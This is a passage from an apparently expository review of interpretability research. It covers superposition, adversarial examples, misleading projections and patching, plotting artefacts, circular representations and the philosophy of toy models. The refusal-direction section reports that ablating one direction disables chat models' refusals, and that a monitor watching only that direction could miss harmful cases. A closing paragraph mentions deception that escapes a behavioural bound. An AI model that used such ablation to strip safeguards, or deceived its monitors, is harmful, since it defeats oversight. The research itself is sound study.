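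The overlap measurement is weak evidence, because random directions also have a mean squared cosine of $1/m$, so an untrained matrix would give the same result. The exponent, which is close to 1, is stronger evidence. But wider models are also deeper, and extra depth lowers the loss too. Liu and colleagues assume that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they didn't measure that rate. Training models of different widths at a fixed depth would be a better test. The measurements also cover only the last matrix, so they aren't direct evidence about superposition in the intermediate layers.

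If they are right, superposition is worth encouraging, and they suggest training methods that would do so to improve the performance of smaller models, though people who want to read a network's features would prefer less superposition.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Interference could cause this. Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 300 others, and an attacker can change the input features by a vector of length 1. Without superposition, the best attack puts the whole change on the target feature and raises its readout by 1. With superposition, the best attack puts 0.5 on the target and 0.05 on each of the others. The target then contributes 0.5 and the other 300 features contribute 1.5, so the readout rises by 2. Small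 errors almost never add up this way on ordinary inputs, and offsets trained on those inputs don't prevent it.

In Elhage and colleagues' model, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed this with a stronger attack on a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. When Gorton and Lewis trained the model on attacked inputs to make it more robust, it stored fewer features per dimension, with about half as much interference between them.

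*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that many networks have more outputs than dimensions to read them from. The image classifier ResNet-18, for example, reads 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. According to Shi and colleagues, in the study's experiments on small artificial classifiers, the attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cossimilarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The experiments also suggest why an attack on one network often works on another. When correlations in the data pushed separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features, the share of attacks that carried over rose from 5% to 98%.

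There is much less evidence from full-sized networks. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more resistant ones more accurately. They infer that these networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. One reason to doubt this is that in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, an SAE's reconstruction error was a poor guide to the underlying features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a different measure, which estimates an effective number of features from how evenly an SAE's activity is spread. By this measure, training against attacks reduced superposition when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase the number of features when the task was easy. Both measures depend on SAEs, so neither can settle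 the disagreement. Researchers can raise or lower superposition in the toy model and see vulnerability to attack rise or fall with it, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a way to do this in a real network.

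## Projections and clusters used in place of the full model

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector using a dictionary with many more entries than the vector has dimensions. Many researchers instead reduce the activations to a few PCA components or clusters and explain those. In effect, they replace the network with a simpler one, and their explanation applies to the real network only if the two behave alike.

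### A simpler network that agrees until the inputs change

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) built and ran such simpler networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their main task was matching brackets. In a string such as "([]{})", each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. They trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and tested it on closing brackets at least ten places from the opening brackets they match.

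The second layer does the matching. Its attention head gives every position a query vector and a key vector, and each position draws information mainly from earlier positions whose keys have a large dot product with its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified these 32-dimensional vectors either by projecting them onto a few singular directions, which are closely related to PCA components, or by replacing each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They computed the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings.

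On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, the four-dimensional version of the model gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new patterns, the two often disagreed, although the original was still almost perfect. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. Even an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

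One of the strongest components separates odd nesting depths from even ones, which helps match brackets because the number of characters between a bracket and its partner is always even. When the simplified versions made errors, they tended to pick a bracket an even number of places away from the right one. This suggests that they kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some information about the exact depth.

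Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that doesn't depend on any data, in which each position attends only to the position with the highest attention score. This version matched the original network on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied it would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting, rather than underestimating it as with the previous simplification.

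They then trained larger transformers to predict the next character of Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no difference. The gap between Java and the other languages was widest for predictions that repeated a word from earlier in the function. For one head, which appears to be an induction head, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions preserved 75% of these predictions in Java and as few as 61% in one of the other languages.

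Part of the problem may be that the researchers chose the directions using only familiar inputs, in which case adding unfamiliar ones would help. But a feature can matter a lot while accounting for little variance, and in that case more data won't help. The original network's top predictions may also be closer in score on unfamiliar inputs, so that a disturbance of the same size would change more of its answers. In the Java experiment, Friedman and colleagues counted only characters that the original predicted correctly, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Random disturbances of matched size would be a good control.

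Neuroscientists had the same difficulty in early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those stimuli could not have revealed what these neurons do.

### One neuron with several meanings

A change of dataset can also change what a single direction seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

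Each of these lists would have made a convincing explanation by itself. To see how common the effect was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. A coherent list of top sentences is therefore no evidence that the network treats a direction as special.

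This happens because similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, and each dataset occupies its own region. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns of Chile are all in the desert, and the ten northernmost towns of Norway are all in the Arctic. Each group shares a climate because its towns are near each other, but "north" means neither desert nor Arctic.

Some directions keep their meaning across datasets, but most of the trends visible in one dataset are specific to it. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction. This happened for 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23% in one set of Wikipedia passages. About 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both, roughly twice what we would expect if the two sets were unrelated.

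### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Interventions are supposed to protect against such mistakes, but they can mislead as well. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. If the answer changes to match, the replaced activations seem to carry the relevant information. The researcher can also replace only the part along a single direction $v$ of length 1:

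$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h$ holds the original activations and $h'$ those from the other input.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden numbers to show what can go wrong. For an input $x$, the hidden numbers are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal from input to output.

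Suppose we now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third number. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch looks like a complete success, but it worked by picking up a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and writing it into the second, which the network never uses.

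Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives something to a person whose name the model must supply. The model assigns "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the order of the two names to heads in later layers, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues still searched that feed-forward part for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had come in the other order. For comparison, they ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

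| What they patched | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The percentages show how much the patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for "Mary" over "John". Above 100%, the model prefers "John" on average. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later in the model. Removing the direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its influence, and replacing the whole layer had the opposite effect from patching the direction. In another test, the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, and a search found a direction with an even stronger influence, so the search itself had evidently created the pathway.

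This may also explain why an edit that makes a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can work in layers that don't seem to store the tower's location. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are nearly equivalent to patches along one direction, so they can use an inactive pathway too.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will have a disconnected part. Their example is the small network's third hidden number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove its disconnected part and patch from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8.

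In that calculation, Wu and colleagues remove part of a vector, which shortens it, and then patch with the shortened vector. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and restoring that length makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under the same treatment, because with a single output both directions reduce to the same one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't tell good directions from bad ones in this network, though for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden numbers swaps the two roles.

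The reply is stronger on the experiments. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a measure based on log-odds can show a large change when behaviour barely changes, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The change here was larger than that, since a 47% cut in log-odds takes odds of 33 to 1 down to about 6.5 to 1. They also object that, for the factual task, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and never tested it on others.

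Both groups agree about where the model stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed the prediction in about 70% of cases by patching the residual stream and in 4% by patching the feed-forward layer. They found that the information was spread over many attention heads, none of which was enough alone. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that works when patched but otherwise does nothing. Whatever it is called, a successful patch doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction.

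### What t-SNE and UMAP keep

People also simplify activations so they can plot them. Different groups often overlap in PCA plots, so many researchers prefer t-SNE or UMAP, which map the data nonlinearly to keep neighbouring points together.

In t-SNE, each point $i$ divides a total weight of 1 among all the others according to their distances $d_{ij}$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

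The method sets the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on the page to reproduce these weights as closely as possible.

Adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that defines each t-SNE weight by the same factor, so the weights don't change. Suppose points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 2. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE draws exactly the same plots. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this fact in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

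Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others. Even a remote outlier has to give its full weight to some neighbours, so it ends up near them in the plot. When they added a single point at the overall average of two clear clusters in a high-dimensional space, the plot no longer showed the clusters. In many dimensions, points at distance $r$ from the centre are about $1.4r$ from each other, because their directions are nearly perpendicular. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.

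Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP plots to display the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, and they have argued about these plots for years. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) conclude that the plots do more harm than good in exploratory work. To make their case, they forced cell data into the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type at least as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

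Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result and also checked whether a cell's neighbours on the page belonged to its own type. With t-SNE and UMAP they did over 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. However, fewer than four of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the page were among its ten nearest in the full data. So t-SNE and UMAP usually place a point near others of its type, but the distances between groups mean little. According to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, the two methods can also hide differences in density and make groups appear connected by paths that don't exist.

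Clusters often look more distinct in these plots than they are in the full data. Bergam and colleagues would call this exaggeration, but Lause and colleagues suspect that the problem is in the full-data distances. Their suspicion is reasonable, because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change a t-SNE plot. But the plot can't show whether the amount it leaves out was noise, so any cluster needs checking in the full data. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT. A UMAP plot suggested that their datasets occupy separate regions, and a linear classifier on the full activations confirmed it.

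UMAP can also reveal a shape that PCA leaves folded up. Perich reports that UMAP uncovered the doughnut in the activity of a rat's grid cells. Theorists had predicted the doughnut, which makes it much more credible than a shape someone merely noticed on a plot.

### Why PCA draws waves and arches

PCA has its own favourite shapes. Suppose we measure something at many positions, and the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, as it roughly does for pixels in photographs or moments in a slow recording. PCA looks for patterns that the covariance matrix only stretches. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) gives a short proof that waves are such patterns:

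$$\sum_x c(x-x')\,\sin(x+\alpha) = \Big[\sum_z c(z)\cos z\Big]\sin(x'+\alpha)$$

The covariance $c$ is the same in both directions, so the other terms cancel and the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant. The data don't need to oscillate for this to happen. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) describes work by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn in which PCA produced waves from signals that were merely smooth, or from time-shifted copies of one brief signal. Plotting one of these waves against another gives a smooth curve, as it did for random walks.

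Arches in low-dimensional maps come from data with a hidden order. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) used multidimensional scaling to map 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they voted differently in 2005. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. They explain this by suggesting that the members lie roughly along a line from left to right, but the map relies mainly on short distances. They replaced each distance $d$ with $1 - e^{-d}$, which compresses long distances more than short ones. Three people at 0, 0.5 and 1 on the line are then 0.39 from their neighbours, but the two ends are only 0.63 apart instead of the 0.78 a straight line would need, so the line has to bend. A horseshoe is therefore good evidence of an ordering, but its curve has no political meaning.

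The same shapes appear in research on training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses PCA plots to track networks during training and warns that turning points in the curves may mean nothing. It treats one as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar inputs changed along with it.

Comparing a model's responses with matched artificial ones can separate real waves from these artefacts. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examines how the curve detectors of the image classifier InceptionV1 respond as a curve turns through 360 degrees. Their response contains waves that repeat two and three times per turn. Waves can describe any response, so finding some isn't informative by itself, but artificial responses made from the orientation alone, with and without noise, contained about a hundredth as much of these waves.

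PCA can also hide a real wave. Networks that learn modular addition place numbers on circles of several frequencies. In one network from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the first two components both have frequency 35, and plotting them against each other shows a circle. The third has frequency 8, and plotting it against the first gives a tangled curve. Someone who saw only that second plot could conclude that the network doesn't use circles.

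### Circles and curves that models use

In 2024, Engels and coauthors found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months as points on another. They then moved a model's representation to other points on the circle while it answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed accordingly, so these models use the circles for this arithmetic. The circles may not be the whole mechanism, since Todd and colleagues found almost no benefit from copying cleaner circles into Llama-3.1-8B.

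Interventions matter even more for the character-counting curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average states change smoothly from one count to the next, so PCA would have produced a winding curve whether or not the model used it. The good evidence that the model uses the curve comes from an intervention that shifted the model's line breaks. They also traced how the model uses the curve. Some attention heads rotate it so that the current count lines up with the line's maximum length when only a few characters remain.

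In 2026, Karkada and coauthors traced such shapes to a symmetry in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are, so moving both forward by the same amount changes little. Their paper proves that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in simple models of word meaning.

Four seasons are enough to see why. Give each season a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with its opposite:

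$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Apart from a constant pattern, the matrix has two patterns with positive eigenvalues, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1. Used as coordinates, they put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning puts them on an open curve. The same mathematics produces PCA's waves, but here it describes what the model learned, not just how someone plotted it.

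Karkada and coauthors also removed every sentence that mentions two months together, and the circle remained. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects many other words. A word such as "snow" links December to January even if the two never share a sentence. So a model can acquire a circle from the statistics of its training text without having to calculate with months, and only an intervention shows whether the model uses the circle to calculate.

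### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and coauthors reported that a single direction in a chat model's internal states controls whether it refuses a request. They found this direction in each of 13 open models by subtracting the average internal state over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. Removing the direction made the models far less likely to refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Few simplified pictures have passed both tests across so many models.

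The difference between two groups' averages can merge two signals that usually occur together. Suppose a model has one signal for a harmful request and another for refusing, along perpendicular directions. Ordinary harmful requests give (1, 1) and harmless ones give (0, 0). The difference is (1, 1), and removing that direction takes both signals to zero, as if there were only one. A request that gives (1, 0) would show that there are two, because removing the same direction leaves (0.5, −0.5).

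Later studies found more than one direction. Jiachen Zhao and coauthors reported in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction changed whether it judged a request harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly changed whether it refused. In the same year, Wollschläger and coauthors found cones in which every direction controls refusal. They also found that intervening on one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other, because later layers mix them. The single direction still works well for controlling refusal of ordinary requests, but it leaves out too much to describe how a model decides to refuse. A safety monitor that tracked only this direction could miss cases where a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

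### Whether different models agree

If separately trained models learn the same shapes, those shapes may reflect something outside any one model. Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the regularities that a theory of deep learning could build on. Some researchers go further and propose that models' representations converge on a common picture of the world as the models grow.

Measuring agreement means choosing a measure. A popular one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' patterns of similarity over the same $n$ inputs:

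$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations after subtracting the averages, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, but unrelated models still score above 0. If both sets of activations are pure noise of width $d$, the score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096, so wider models would appear to agree more even if they had learned nothing.

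Another kind of measure counts the nearest neighbours that an input has in both models. Among 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models share about 1% of an input's ten nearest neighbours by chance, whatever their width.

In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected both global and neighbour-based measures of similarity between models. They shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, then compared the real score with the shuffled scores. Most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained, even between image and text models, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not.

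## General criticisms of simplified models and the replies

So far, experiments have tested one simplified model or analogy at a time, but critics also object to this way of reasoning in general. They say that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions, and that simple models mostly recover facts everyone already knew. They also say that trained networks depend too much on their data for a small model to capture, and that a description can be right on average but miss the rare behaviour that safety depends on. Philosophers of science have studied what conclusions an analogy or a caricature can support, and some of their distinctions help in judging these complaints.

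### What an analogy can support

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because they resemble Earth in several ways. Mars, for example, orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out this argument in two columns, a layout it takes from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The accepted similarities are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever we know about Earth but haven't yet checked on Mars, including life. (John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921.) An argument by analogy predicts that an item in the neutral analogy will turn out to be a similarity.

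Hesse also distinguished horizontal relations, the similarities between the columns, from vertical relations, such as cause and effect within one column. Even a long list of similarities does little to support a prediction unless the similarities are relevant to the predicted feature. The fact that Mars has moons supports Reid's conclusion only if moons matter for life.

Comparing training to a walker descending a hillside shows why this distinction is useful. Height and slope belong to the positive analogy (known similarities), and the number of dimensions belongs to the negative analogy (known differences). Getting stuck in a hollow was part of the neutral analogy (features not yet known to carry over) until people tested it. But whether a hollow traps anything depends on the number of dimensions, so the prediction that training would get stuck relied on a known difference. Similarly, buying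 more lottery tickets helps because the tickets don't affect each other, which isn't true of subnetworks.

An analogy can still help researchers choose what to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. Another analogy misled some nineteenth-century physicists, who thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for patterns like musical overtones. Quantum theory later explained that light in a completely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when people construct data to fit it. Someone who expects a phase transition could accidentally do this by choosing a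 score that changes abruptly.

### Why a caricature can explain

People usually want a toy model to explain something, not just suggest what to test. Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a model can explain even when much of what it describes is false. Their main example is a model of a fluid in which particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. No real fluid looks like this, but averaged over many particles, the model's flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as a real fluid's, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

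Batterman and Rice say that a model explains a system not because the two share the features that matter, which is the usual view, but because someone has shown that the other details make no difference. Physicists call this insensitivity to detail universality. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences. A highly simplified model can explain a real fluid if someone has shown that both belong to the same class.

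Physicists show this with renormalization. They replace small groups of parts with averages, rescale the result, and repeat. For example, adding two independent random numbers from the same distribution, with an average of zero, and dividing the sum by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the spread the same. But the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Ten rounds combine 1,024 numbers and leave 1/32 of the original skewness. If the original spread is finite, the distribution approaches a bell curve whatever its original shape. Physicists would call the skewness irrelevant because it shrinks with each round, and a non-zero average relevant because it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each round.

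Three features of the fluid remain after this treatment, and the grid model has all of them: its particles affect only their neighbours, it conserves quantities such as momentum, and its grid is sufficiently symmetric.

In 2015, the philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections to the view that a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same class. First, the fluid would then also explain the model, which no scientist would accept. Second, belonging to the same class is itself a shared feature, so the account isn't really an alternative to the usual one, which appeals to shared features. Third, an explanation can be good without explaining its own premises. For example, a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why the symmetry holds.

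*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that they want to explain a general pattern, why so many different fluids flow alike, and not the behaviour of any particular fluid. The first objection therefore doesn't apply. The paper adds that unless we show that the details are irrelevant, the match between grid and fluid could be a coincidence, and we wouldn't know how far to trust it. Lange's point about shared features is harder to answer, but it matters less in practice, because on either view anyone who relies on a caricature needs some reason to think the omitted details don't matter.

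Simplified models of neural networks usually lack a theoretical reason for leaving details out. Albantakis describes a distinction between embedded toy models, which belong to an established theory, and autonomous ones, which don't. The standard model of a magnet is embedded in statistical mechanics, which helps physicists work out what they can leave out. The equations for fox and rabbit populations are autonomous, and most toy models of language models are closer to this kind.

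Without such a theory, universality can become an excuse for a model's failures. *Universality* (2021), a blog post, describes how this happened with self-organized criticality, the idea that many systems evolve on their own to the edge of a phase transition. Supporters of the idea justified very simple models by saying that details don't matter, and they gave the same defense when a model's output didn't fit reality, even though a poor fit is evidence that some omitted detail does matter.

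### Choosing the analogy to fit the conclusion

The debate about AI risk has many selective analogies. Some people compare training a powerful AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its owner as an adult. One critic asked why the comparison was to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. Another common analogy compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but didn't make that their conscious goal. By this analogy, an AI might also end up with goals that its training didn't aim for. Comparing training to what one person learns in a lifetime leads to a less alarming conclusion.

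The critic accepted that these analogies can show misaligned AI is possible, but argued that they can't show it is likely. Estimating a probability from analogies would require collecting all the relevant cases, including those that suggest misalignment is unlikely.

Others replied that analogies quickly reveal where people disagree, and that forecasts which seem to avoid them often rely on them anyway. Even a "straightforward extrapolation" depends on choosing which trend to extend. They suggested pairing every analogy with a rival and arguing about which fits better. Hesse's vertical relations provide a basis for judging the fit. For example, dogs are gentle largely because people bred them to be, so the useful question is how closely training resembles breeding, which researchers can study in existing models.

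Selective analogies do less lasting damage when they are easy to test. The lottery metaphor was popular for years, but Martinelli and coauthors could check it by putting winning tickets inside larger networks. Nobody can run the corresponding test on an AI that doesn't exist yet, so the criticism applies most strongly to arguments about future systems.

### Explaining what everyone already knew

A researcher can try many toy models and report the one that reproduces a known result. The match is then weak evidence for that model, because another model might match equally well and imply something different. For example, the two toy models of the gradient's alignment to a few sharp directions match equally well but have different implications.

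Some simple models have correctly predicted new results. The wedge model of the loss landscape predicted low-loss connections among many networks at once, and the theory of competing circuits predicted that a network could lose an ability it had grokked. Few of the proposed models have had such success so far.

Toy models can also be useful without predicting anything new. McKenzie argues that they may reveal the minimum that a phenomenon requires. The linear network with two components learns in sudden steps although it has no nonlinear neurons. This one example is enough to establish that a step in a loss curve isn't evidence that nonlinear neurons caused it, but the steps in a large network may have a different cause from those in the linear one.

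McKenzie contrasts toy models with effective theories, which are meant to describe a system accurately at a particular scale. For example, the equations engineers use for fluids ignore molecules but predict real flows. Critics who want reliable numbers are asking for an effective theory. The rules for transferring learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones come closer to being one than most other work on networks, although they work partly for a different reason than the one given in the original derivation.

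### Too much depends on the data

Researchers showed in 2016 that ordinary networks can memorise random labels, which have no pattern that could generalise. The same kind of network does generalise from real labels, so its design and training method alone can't explain the difference. Critics conclude that a small model with artificial data leaves out the main thing that needs explaining.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a related argument against bottom-up explanation, the attempt to understand a network by working out what its small parts do and how they combine. They argued that complex systems seldom reduce to simple mechanisms, and gave the example of meteorologists, who don't forecast the weather by following molecules. They also doubted that anyone could compress a model of perhaps a terabyte into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommended working top-down,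 starting from patterns spread across many neurons.

Their argument doesn't count against all simplified pictures. Top-down methods often look for a direction in activation space and push the model along it. This picture is also low-dimensional, and it has the weaknesses that researchers found in the misalignment and refusal directions. The point about compression gives good reason not to expect a complete explanation of a large model, but a short explanation of one behaviour may still be possible. For example, a curve in six dimensions explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line.

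Simon and colleagues answer that we need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learning method does well on every possible dataset. In an online discussion of their work, one commenter concluded from this that the explanation must lie in the data. Another replied that the learner matters as well, since a rock doesn't generalise however much data it is given. The second reading is better because the theorems concern how well the learner matches the data.

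Complicated data can also have simple statistics. In many languages, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common. Images and sounds also follow power laws. Simon and colleagues also describe image generators with quite different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If so much of the design makes no difference, a simple account of what these networks learn is more plausible. Theorists have already found a simple account of the circle in which language models arrange the months.

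Nobody has found anything comparable for most of what language models do. As the first commenter pointed out, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory can derive this from the three tasks' loss functions.

Physicists have sometimes modeled complicated systems by treating the unknown details as random. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (Bauer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Eugene Wigner and Freeman Dyson used random matrices to predict statistical properties of the uranium nucleus, and how ecologists later did the same for interactions between species. Biologists objected that ecosystems aren't random. In preliminary work, Goyal's group started with random interactions and let the species evolve, and the surviving communities developed a consistent, predictable structure. This suggests that network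 theorists could answer the objection about data by starting from random weights and letting training on realistic data supply the structure. The data would still have to be realistic in the respects that matter, and in most cases nobody knows which those are.

### Right on average

Simon and colleagues prioritize a theory that predicts averages accurately over one that gives strict worst-case bounds. This is sensible for choosing a learning rate, but it may not be enough for safety, because a model that behaves well on almost every input can still do serious harm on the rest.

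Universality is a weak defence here because the details that averaging removes from the middle of a distribution still matter in its tails. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, each taking an independent, exponentially distributed time with an average of one minute. The total time averages 1,000 minutes with a standard deviation of about 32, and a bell curve describes ordinary delays well. For a delay of at least six standard deviations above the average, the bell curve gives a probability of 1 in a billion, but the true probability is about 1 in 140 million. At ten standard deviations, the bell curve's estimate is too low by a factor of about 5,000.

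Projections have the same problem. Suppose a network's internal state has 4,096 dimensions and length 1, and a projection keeps 100 of those dimensions and 95% of the squared length. The discarded part has length $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. If a later layer reads it along a random direction, the typical effect is $0.22/\sqrt{3996}$, or 0.0035. If the discarded part lines up with what that layer reads, the effect is 0.22, which is 63 times larger. Tests on ordinary inputs could easily miss this larger effect, which an attacker would look for.

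Greenspan and colleagues propose adapting renormalization to networks to bound the effect of what a simplified description leaves out. A researcher would choose features of the network, an ordering from coarse to fine, a cutoff, and a behaviour to preserve within some error $\epsilon$. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they affect that behaviour, and a guarantee that changes confined to the discarded features can't alter the behaviour by more than $\epsilon$. Current tools such as sparse autoencoders come with no such guarantee.

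This is the right kind of answer to the criticism, but so far it is only a research plan. In physics, distance or energy provides a natural ordering, and nobody knows what should play that role in a network. Greenspan and colleagues expect strict guarantees to hold first in toy models, and warn that these guarantees may weaken in realistic ones. They also borrow the idea of a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks as the description gets coarser but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour.

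The guarantee they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic, which limits its use for safety. A bound that holds for 99.9999% of inputs would allow 1,000 failures in a billion requests. Any bound also covers only the behaviour the researcher chose to measure. For example, a bound on how often a model gives wrong answers would not protect against deception that leaves the answers correct.

### The case for learning mechanics

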